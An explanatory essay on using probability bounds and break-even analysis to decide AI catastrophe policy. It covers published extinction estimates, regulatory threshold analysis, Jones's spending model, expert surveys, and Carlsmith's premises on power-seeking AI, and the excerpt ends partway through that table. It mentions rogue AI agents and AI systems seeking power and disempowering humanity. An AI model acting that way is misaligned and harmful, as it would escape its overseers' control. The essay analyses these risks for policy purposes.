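# When AI risk policy can rest on bounds instead of point estimates

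## What a bounding argument is

A bounding argument is an argument that a decision is right for every probability above, or below, a stated level. In debates about artificial intelligence, it is usually something like "the policy would be worth it even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1%." Catastrophe here mostly means human extinction, though some people also count a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of such an event, and the people who know the technology best disagree widely about it. A bounding argument may let them agree on what to do without first agreeing on the probability.

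### How far apart the published probabilities are

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, put "about a 50% chance" on everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, TIME, October 3, 2026). He did not claim that this estimate was precise. He argued that the basic disputes about AI will probably stay open until it is too late to change course, so people have to act before anyone settles them. He wants a pause in AI development now.

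Nate Soares gives a higher estimate. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked for years on making advanced AI behave as intended. In October, a podcast host asked him about the next ten years, and he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

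Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural-network methods behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with rogue AI agents came from bad oversight and design, and that companies could have prevented them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that there was "a 0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

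Many of the widely quoted figures fall in between. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which is not quite the same event. In the largest structured exercise, in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that answers within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and that the highest group median was 4.75%, among specialists in existential risk.

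Some warnings about AI include no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and soon. Leaving out a number may well be more honest, but people can't weigh a risk against the cost of a policy until they decide roughly how large the risk has to be. A bounding argument is a way to decide that.

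### What kind of number this is

Probability can mean a frequency or a degree of belief, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* illustrates the difference with John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. His figure was a frequency, and anyone with the same records could check it. A degree of belief is how confident a person is in a claim, given their evidence. Every published probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. The only formal requirement for such numbers is that they be consistent with each other, so someone who gives extinction a 30% probability has to give survival 70%.

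Cosmos Institute regards this as a serious defect. A forecaster who said 30% and survives can point to the other 70%, so no outcome anyone lives to see would show the number was wrong. Shendruk more bluntly calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign".

The hunches come in different forms. Irving's 50% is a point estimate, a single number offered as a best guess. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a lower bound, or floor, putting the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. A floor is a level the probability is claimed to reach or exceed, and an upper bound, or ceiling, is a level it is claimed not to exceed. A floor of 10% is compatible with a best guess of 12% or 90%, so a person can be confident in a floor while having no real best guess.

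### The break-even inequality

Turning a probability into a decision requires the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe without some policy, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. With no policy, the expected loss is p × L. Now suppose the policy removes a share r of the risk and costs C, which people pay whether or not the catastrophe was ever coming. The remaining expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, and the total with the policy is that amount plus C. The policy is the better choice when its total is smaller than p × L. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

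p × r × L > C.

The left side is the loss the policy can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, written p*:

p* = C / (rL).

Above p* the policy is worth its cost, and below p* it is not.

Take a town below a river that may flood. An evacuation costs $1 million and would avoid 80% of a $500 million loss, so it saves $400 million if the flood comes. The break-even probability is 1 divided by 400, or 0.25%. (The evacuation makes the damage smaller and leaves the flood just as likely, whereas an AI policy would usually aim to make the catastrophe less likely. The product p × r × L is the same either way.)

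Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a flood at 1% and another puts it at 30%. Evacuating saves an expected $4 million by the first estimate and $120 million by the second. Both figures exceed the $1 million cost of evacuating, so both engineers should support evacuation without first resolving their disagreement.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has used the same arithmetic for AI without committing himself to a value of p. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That total is correct only if the 0.1% is an absolute drop, a tenth of a percentage point, applied to a world population of a little over eight billion. In the symbols above, this drop is p × r, so the fraction of the risk that mathematicians would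 have to remove still depends on p. They would have to remove one part in 500 of a 50% risk but a tenth of a 1% risk, which is far more to expect of a new research institute.

### Four premises

The engineers' case looks almost too easy, because the example supplies everything the argument needs. A bounding argument has four premises:

1. The break-even level is right.
2. The bound clears it: a floor lies above p*, or a ceiling lies below it.
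3. The policy's net benefit rises with p.
4. The comparison covers the right options.

A mistake about the break-even level, p*, can overturn the conclusion even when everyone is right about the river. Suppose the flood would mostly destroy buildings, which can't be evacuated, so that r, the share of the loss that leaving prevents, is 8% instead of 80%. Then p* is 2.5%. The engineer who puts the chance of a flood at 30% should still leave, but the one who puts it at 1% should now stay. For AI policies, r is usually the least certain of the three inputs, and estimating L involves deciding what price to put on everybody's life. Economists have tried to supply figures. Charles Jones, for example, has modeled how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI.

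Whether a bound can be compared with the break-even level depends partly on whether both concern the same event over the same years. Huang's 0% covers the period to 2030. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also argued against extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), partly on the ground that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a workable way to kill everyone. But he also wrote that machines will presumably be superintelligent eventually. Even a sound bound on the risk before 2030 doesn't limit the risk after 2030, so a policy that would do most of its good in the 2030s needs a bound for the 2030s.

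A floor can also bound the wrong quantity. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that reasonable people should allow "at least a 1% chance" of artificial superintelligence within five years. To turn this floor on the technology's arrival into a floor on catastrophe, one has to multiply it by the chance of catastrophe once the technology exists. If that chance is at least 10%, the floor drops to 0.1%. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, which follows the same steps, did not accept even the 1%, reasoning that superintelligence might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability for any single decade is very small.

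People rarely state the premise that net benefit rises with p, because it holds automatically in the simple formula, p × r × L − C, as long as r stays the same. But r may fall as p rises. Suppose the second engineer says 30% because the dam above the town is cracking, and the only road out runs beneath the dam. The cracks that make the flood likely also make the evacuation dangerous, which lowers r. If r falls far enough, a higher probability no longer strengthens the case for leaving, and it is no longer safe to argue from "even if it were only 1%".

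A bound that settles one comparison between options can leave another unsettled. Suppose the town could instead put up an emergency barrier, which costs $20 million and would avoid 99% of the loss. Compared with doing nothing, the barrier breaks even at about a 4% chance of a flood. Its supporters could truthfully tell the council that it would be worth building even if the chance were only 5%. But at 5% the barrier's expected net benefit is $4.75 million, while the evacuation's is $19 million. The barrier is better than the evacuation only above 20%, where its extra expected savings exceed its extra $19 million in cost. So the two engineers, who agree that evacuating is better than doing nothing, disagree about whether to build the barrier. In a debate over whether to "do something about AI", many comparisons of this kind go unstated.

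### Floors for caution, ceilings for going ahead

Most people who offer a floor want more caution. They argue that the risk is at least as high as the floor and that the floor is already above the break-even level, so the policy is justified. Nanda called his own floor "ridiculously high", which makes sense only relative to some idea of how much risk people should accept.

A ceiling is used to argue against a precaution. If the risk is at most a certain level, and that level is below break-even, the precaution is not worth taking. Huang gave his 0% in an interview in which he also said the industry should go "as fast as we can", though not faster than it should, and that companies should put engineering effort into safety. He thinks existing law is enough for now. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that much of the industry runs on and so gains from speed, which is a reason to check the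 ceiling carefully but does not make it false.

Huang claimed more than he needed. If p is zero, p × r × L is zero and no precaution is worth paying for, but a p of zero is very hard to defend. Cosmos Institute, which is itself critical of these probabilities, rejects a similar 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen because nobody can rule out an event that has never happened, under conditions nobody has tested. A ceiling on p only has to lie below p*. An engineer who could show that the chance of a flood was no more than 0.1% would have made the case against evacuating, since the evacuation would cost $1 million and save at most an expected $400,000.

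Showing that a lower bound of "at least 1%" has no support does not establish an upper bound, so the risk could still be 1% or higher. If Shendruk is right that these figures have no data behind them, her criticism counts against Huang's zero as much as against Nanda's 10%.

Someone can state a bound as their own belief, as Nanda did, or as one that any reasonable person must accept, as the forum post does with its 1%. An argument meant to persuade people who disagree needs the second, more demanding kind of claim, because it has to persuade even the person with the lowest estimate.

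### When the range straddles the break-even level

The town evacuated without anyone learning more about the river, and the engineers did not have to compromise on 15%. A bound can settle a decision in this way even when the probability remains unknown. Governments already do something similar. As Cosmos Institute points out, they fund pandemic preparedness without a headline figure for the chance of the next pandemic. They only need to judge that the chance is high enough to justify the cost.

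The decision depends on where the range of plausible probabilities lies relative to the break-even level, p*, and hardly at all on how wide the range is. The engineers' estimates differed by a factor of thirty, but both led to the same decision. Had they said 0.2% and 0.3%, their estimates would have differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, but they would have disagreed about what to do because the break-even level of 0.25% falls between them. At 0.2% the evacuation loses an expected $200,000, and at 0.3% it gains the same amount. When the plausible range straddles p* like this, no bound that both engineers accept will decide the question.

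Published probabilities for AI risk fall on both sides of many possible values of p*. If we ignore differences in dates and definitions, Nanda and Irving should support an AI policy with a break-even probability of 5%, while the median existential-risk specialist of 2022, at 4.75%, should narrowly oppose it. If the policy's designers could cut its cost by four fifths, p* would fall to 1% and the specialist should support it too. LeCun would presumably still oppose it. No cost reduction would persuade someone whose probability really is zero, so supporters would have to convince that person that zero is too low.

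## Calculating the probability at which a policy breaks even

The formula p* = C/(rL) needs three numbers, and for an AI policy all three are open to dispute. American agencies face a milder version of this problem when they write a rule against a harm they can't measure. They use break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost and then judging whether a benefit of that size is believable.

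### Break-even analysis in US regulation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major federal regulations, uses its Circular A-4 to ask agencies to compare a proposed rule with the main alternatives and to put dollar figures on as many benefits and costs as they can. When an important benefit has no figure, the 2003 version calls for a "threshold" or break-even analysis, which finds how small that benefit could be before the rule stops being worthwhile. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, agencies also have to analyze the uncertainties quantitatively.

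The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is now in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a revised *Circular No. A-4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, the White House ordered OMB's director to reinstate the 2003 version (*Executive Order 14192*, 2025), and OMB did so on February 12. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no later memorandum on the circular.

The same order limits what a good break-even result can achieve. An agency that proposes a new regulation has to name at least ten existing ones for repeal, and for fiscal year 2025 the new rules together had to cost "significantly less than zero". Those requirements are based on costs alone, so a rule can pass a break-even test easily and still need offsetting. The order exempts regulations that concern national security or homeland security, an exemption that might cover some AI rules.

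Break-even analysis has also been used in homeland security, where the uncertainty resembles that of AI risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials could estimate what a security rule would cost and how much damage an attack would do, but they had little idea how likely an attack was or how many attacks the rule would stop. In 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, analyzed a rule that required travelers entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico, including Americans, to carry a passport or an equivalent document. They used a model built for insurers to estimate the expected annual loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on the dollar value they assigned to casualties. They found that the rule would break even if it prevented 7% to 13% of that loss. If the real risk were half as large, the rule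 would have to prevent twice that percentage of the loss to break even.

In this report's notation, Willis and LaTourrette borrowed an estimate of p × L and solved for r. They found that checking passports at land crossings would have to prevent about a tenth of the country's losses from terrorism to break even. Somebody still had to judge whether the checks would prevent that much.

### Reading a probability off a budget

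In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, worked backwards from spending to probability. His inverse cost-benefit analysis divides what a society already spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the probability at which the spending breaks even. If a government spends $34 million a year to prevent a loss of $3.4 quadrillion (a price for the whole US population, explained below), the implied probability is one in 100 million a year.

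An official who thinks the real chance is one in 1,000 would then have to explain the budget, which may be far too small. But dividing the cost by L alone gives p × r, which equals p only if the money removes the entire risk. The official could defend the same budget by saying that it removes just one part in 100,000 of the risk and that nothing better is available. Budgets also result from habit and bargaining, so the implied probability may not be one anybody believes. Posner's method is good for exposing a mismatch between what a government says about a risk and what it spends, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

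### Jones's starting point: Covid and the value of a life

Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In earlier work, he asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back on economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%. So if losing 4% of GDP was a sensible response to Covid, something comparable might be sensible for AI.

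Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and it is weak evidence. He notes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was optimal. Also, the 0.3% died even though people had cut back, so measuring the benefit of the 4% would require knowing how many more would have died otherwise.

Regulators in the United States value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million. Lowering a person's risk of dying by 1 percentage point is therefore worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the risk might materialize, this comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year. These figures assume the spending removes the risk completely, so Jones multiplies them by how effective the spending is.

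At the same price, removing a 0.3% risk of death from Covid is worth $30,000 per person. Cutting back cost 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 per person, so it would have broken even if it removed about 11% of that risk.

### The model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk of extinction, x. The person chooses x to maximize

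u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

The first term is the satisfaction from consuming now. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts it because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction given the spending. More spending lowers the first term and raises the chance of getting the second. The best x is the one where the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected life. Jones rearranges this condition into

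s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor, v, is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. It is about 180, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. With η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so a little under 2% of GDP should go to safety. Jones calls these inputs lower bounds, though he prints question marks beside η and the risk in the equation.

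The full model replaces η with two assumptions about effectiveness. One is φ, the fraction of the risk that any amount of money could remove. The other is ξ, the fraction of that removable part that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it. If the country spends a share s of GDP for T years, the share of risk removed is

r = φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^(sT)).

In the baseline case the risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. The model's optimum is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

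| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs in which optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP rose to 86.5%.

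The 65.1% is a share of combinations of assumptions, not a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP is right, and it depends on the ranges Jones picked. He seems to have become more careful about this. A draft dated January 2025 described spending at least 1% of GDP as "optimal" in most scenarios, but by March he wrote that it "can be justified".

### When the best amount is nothing

A third of the runs ended at zero, which is a lot for a paper people are likely to remember for its large numbers. Jones gives an approximate condition for this. Zero is optimal when

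ξ × T × W < 1,

where W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. To get W, Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing that is worth 1.2 years of GDP, and since money can remove only half of the risk, W is 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, well above 1.

If money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or works a fifth as well, the left side falls to 0.6 and optimal spending in the model is zero. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3. So someone who accepts Jones's model and his 1% risk can still conclude that the country should spend nothing, because they are more pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk.

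The baseline optimum fails the simple break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. (Measuring income by consumption per person, as the model does, lowers the cost to about $88,000, which still exceeds the benefit.) The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the model weighs the spending against the value of a life as if it lasted one year instead of ten. Counting all ten years changes the 3 in the condition above to 0.3 and reduces the optimal spending in the baseline case to zero. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem.

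We can still calculate the break-even probability, p*, directly from Jones's assumptions about effectiveness. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person and, with φ and ξ at one half, removes about 3.3% of the risk, which gives a p* of about 2.5%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Anyone who accepts either estimate should still support the spending, but someone who puts the risk at 1%, as Jones does in his baseline, should not, unless they think the money would work better than he assumed.

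### Why leaving out future generations makes the case stronger

Jones's main results give no weight to people who are not yet alive. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make the same choice in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Longtermists, people concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes, often argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't build policy on that argument, because many voters reject its premise and because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

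In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and count only the present generation. They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, which puts an individual's risk of dying in one at about 1.03% per decade. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, they estimate an American's risk at about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

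Their argument rests on a bound, so these numbers don't need to be exact. They write, "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." But they do need the risks to exceed that value in the decade when the money is spent, and they concede that the worst period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away.

Leaving out future generations makes such an argument conservative, because counting a further benefit makes L larger, and a larger L makes p* smaller. If a policy is worth its cost when only living Americans count, it is still worth it after adding their descendants or the other 95% of the world. The p* calculated without them is therefore too high, and a lower bound on the probability that exceeds it also exceeds the true p*. People can accept the result whether they give future people no weight or a great deal.

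This works in one direction only, because a policy that fails the test with benefits left out might pass with them included. Leaving out a cost, by contrast, makes p* look too low. If a policy would also deprive future people of something, for example by delaying a useful technology, their losses count as costs too, and leaving future people out of the calculation is no longer obviously cautious.

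### A $30 billion policy

Suppose the United States decided to spend $30 billion a year for ten years on AI safety research, testing and inspections. That is about 0.1% of GDP, or $88 per person per year. The total cost, C, is $300 billion. If the catastrophe kills everyone in the country, the loss, L, is 340 million lives at $10 million each, which is $3.4 quadrillion. Without any discounting,

p* = $300 billion / (r × $3.4 quadrillion) = 0.0088% / r.

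Everything now depends on r:

| Share of risk removed (r) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 88% |

If the policy removes 1% of the risk, people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and at 50% should both support it, like the two flood engineers. But two people who agree that p is 5% may still disagree about the policy because they disagree about r, the share of the risk it removes. Someone who thinks r is 1% should support the policy, and someone who thinks it is 0.1% should oppose it.

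That is some progress, because r is about a particular policy and people can examine its parts. Suppose that half of the risk comes from AI systems built in the United States, that inspectors would find one dangerous system in five before it did any harm, and that the finding would lead to an effective fix one time in ten. Multiplying these gives an r of 1%. An engineer or a former inspector could comment on each of these guesses. But none of them comes from data, and an error in a single factor can move p* as far as the gap between Jones's 1% and Irving's 50%. Jones's baseline assumptions would put r for this policy at about 0.36%, and p* again at about 2.5%.

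Whether the policy breaks even can depend on a difference in r that experts would probably struggle to detect. Shulman and Thornley's method, applied only to Ord's 10% estimate for AI, puts an American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in the next decade at about 0.6%. That is above the break-even level of 0.44% if r is 2%, but below the break-even level if r is 1%.

Discounting matters much less. If the catastrophe would come at the end of the ten years, discounting shrinks its loss more than the costs, since most of the costs come earlier. With r at 1%, p* rises from 0.88% to 0.97% at the 2% discount rate in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, and to 1.0% at the 3% rate and 1.2% at the 7% rate in the 2003 version. Reinstating the 2003 version made such a policy slightly harder to justify, but a small error in r would change p* more.

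### Can the value of a life be multiplied by 340 million?

An obvious objection is that $3.4 quadrillion is meaningless, because it is more than 100 times the country's annual GDP and nobody could ever pay it. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, mostly by looking at how much more employers have to pay people to do dangerous jobs. If a worker wants an extra $1,000 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million, but that doesn't mean the worker would accept certain death for that amount.

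This objection matters less for the $30 billion policy than it seems to. In the break-even calculation, each American pays $882 over ten years to reduce their chance of death by about one in 11,300, rather than paying for the whole loss. That is similar to the trade-offs the $10 million figure comes from. The objection is stronger against Jones's $100,000 for a 1% risk, because people who give up more than a year's income will value each remaining dollar more highly. His model allows for this by making each further cut in consumption reduce well-being more than the last.

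The figure may also be too low, because workers who price a risk to their own lives assume that their children and everyone else will survive. Most people would presumably pay more to avoid a one-in-11,300 chance of dying along with everyone they know. I see no good way to measure how much more, but p* is inversely proportional to the value placed on each life. With r at 1%, p* is about 1.8% at $5 million per life and about 0.44% at $20 million. These changes are small compared with those from varying r.

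### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A policy that beats doing nothing may still not be the best use of the money. At $10 million per life, a $300 billion policy breaks even if it saves 30,000 lives in expectation. But if a road-safety program could spend the whole sum saving lives at $1 million each, it would save 300,000. To match that, the AI policy would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by ten times as much. With r at 1%, this raises the break-even probability from 0.9% to about 9%.

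A supporter of the AI policy can reply that a government should fund both, since both save lives for less than $10 million each. That's right as long as the two don't compete for the same money. When a legislature has a fixed sum to hand out, the higher threshold applies, and a lower bound of 1% no longer settles whether to fund the policy. The comparison also has to count the same people on both sides. A critic who points to very cheap ways of saving lives in poor countries also has to count the lives the AI policy might save there.

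### Farber's doubts and Sunstein's defense

Legal scholars have argued about whether a calculation with so much missing from it deserves to be called analysis. Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, calls the case for it "uneasy" in *Breaking Bad?* (2014). Agencies struggle to quantify a benefit, he writes, when the harm has no market price or when nobody understands its probability well. AI catastrophe has both problems, and the second is more serious for break-even analysis. A town that learns its evacuation breaks even at a 0.25% chance of flooding can ask an engineer about the river. If nobody has any idea whether the chance is above or below 0.25%, the town can't use the threshold. An official who already favors the rule can also declare that the probability is surely above the threshold.

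Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, is the method's best-known defender. Regulators have to make decisions even when they can't measure the human consequences, so Sunstein (2024) treats break-even analysis as a form of cost-benefit analysis for regulators who "face serious limitations in knowledge". He admitted in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that it falls short of the full version, because agencies use it when important variables are missing, but he still considered it a way to test whether a regulation would make people better off.

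For AI, I think Sunstein is right that the calculation is worth doing and Farber is right to be uneasy about what officials might do with it. Because both p and r are unknown, the $30 billion policy has no single break-even probability; its benefits exceed its costs only if p × r is above 0.0088%. A person who puts p at 5% and r at 1% therefore can't reject the policy as too expensive at these prices, and a person who thinks r is below 0.0088% should oppose it even if catastrophe is certain. Between those positions, an official who reports only that the policy "breaks even at 0.9%" hides the most important assumption, which is the value of r. Reporting p* for several values of r, as in the table above, would at least show readers which assumption they are being asked to accept.

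## What can support a claim that the risk is at least some level

A supporter who thinks the $30 billion policy would remove 1% of the risk still has to show that the probability of catastrophe, p, is at least 0.9% to justify the policy. People usually try to establish such a floor by polling experts, finding a figure that even skeptics accept, or splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating each one.

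### Surveys of AI researchers

In the most quoted survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

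Neither number is a lower bound on the risk. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and the mean is higher only because some people gave very high answers. The question also had no deadline, so a respondent's 5% could cover centuries, whereas the $30 billion pays for ten years of work. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

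About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part in its survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. Self-selection can change the answer a great deal. The audience at a public event at Harvard, who had chosen to attend, answered nearly the same question, and their mean before the event began was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions other possible reasons for the difference from the AI Impacts result, including a change to the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

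Newer surveys ask more precise questions. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel, called LEAP, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panelists answered separately for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

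| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional answers like these do give a kind of floor. Someone who accepts the top and bottom rows doesn't need to know how fast AI will progress, because any mixture of the two gives a probability between 2% and 10% by 2100. The risk is then at least 2%, provided that slow progress is the safest case. But this floor is for an event that might kill only a tenth of humanity. If a tenth of Americans die instead of all of them, the loss, L, is a tenth as large, and the break-even probability of the $30 billion policy rises from 0.9% to 9%.

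Some surveys don't include probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't set a lower bound on p, since a researcher could favor slowing down even if they think p is low, as long as they also think little would be lost by it.

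The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes closer to what a bounding argument needs, because its respondents compared the risk directly with their own break-even level. The institute surveyed national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. It was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to decide what chance of igniting the atmosphere was low enough to go ahead with the first atomic bomb. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Their answer carries little weight, though, with anyone who would tolerate more risk.

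*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Their answers are weak support for a floor of 10%. The models' training text presumably includes the human surveys and many articles about them, so the answers are hardly independent evidence.

None of these figures is the p in the break-even formula, which is the risk without any policy. Survey respondents usually account for the chance that governments act. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10% if governments do nothing, sees an even chance of a ban that would remove it, and therefore answers 5%. Using that 5% as p halves the ban's estimated benefit. This mistake makes a floor too low but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the policies people expect would reduce the risk.

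### The lowest figure among people who disagree

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to change each other's minds about extinction risks, but few succeeded. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) describes the spread of answers. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Their median was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

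A cautious person might take a number from the bottom of such a range. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the skeptical group's as 0.12%. If both groups accept that the risk is at least 0.12%, both should support a policy that breaks even at a lower risk. Ignoring the difference in dates, the $30 billion policy would meet that condition if it removed about 7% of the risk, but the skeptics should oppose it if it removed only 1%.

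A flaw in this method is that the lowest estimate can never rise as more people are consulted. If the town by the river consulted a hundred engineers instead of two, its lowest estimate would probably drop, even though nobody had learned anything new about the river. Among the named experts in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), estimates range from almost 100% down to Yann LeCun's 0%, so the method would set the floor at zero, which cannot justify any policy.

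Leaving out forecasts of zero may not produce a useful floor, because the lowest remaining answer could be one in a billion, which is nearly as useless. There is a decent argument for leaving them out, since under the logarithmic rule that forecasting sites use to score predictions, someone who gives an event no chance suffers an infinite penalty if it happens. But any answer above zero avoids that penalty, however small it is. Ignoring the lowest quarter of answers is more sensible. Among the AI experts in the tournament, that leaves a floor of 0.25%, but among the superforecasters it leaves a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish from zero on the institute's graph. The floor therefore still depends largely on which group is chosen.

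### Carlsmith's six steps

An argument gives a doubter something to examine, which a poll doesn't. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one kind of AI catastrophe, happening by 2070, into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand the power they could gain | 65% |
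| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% |
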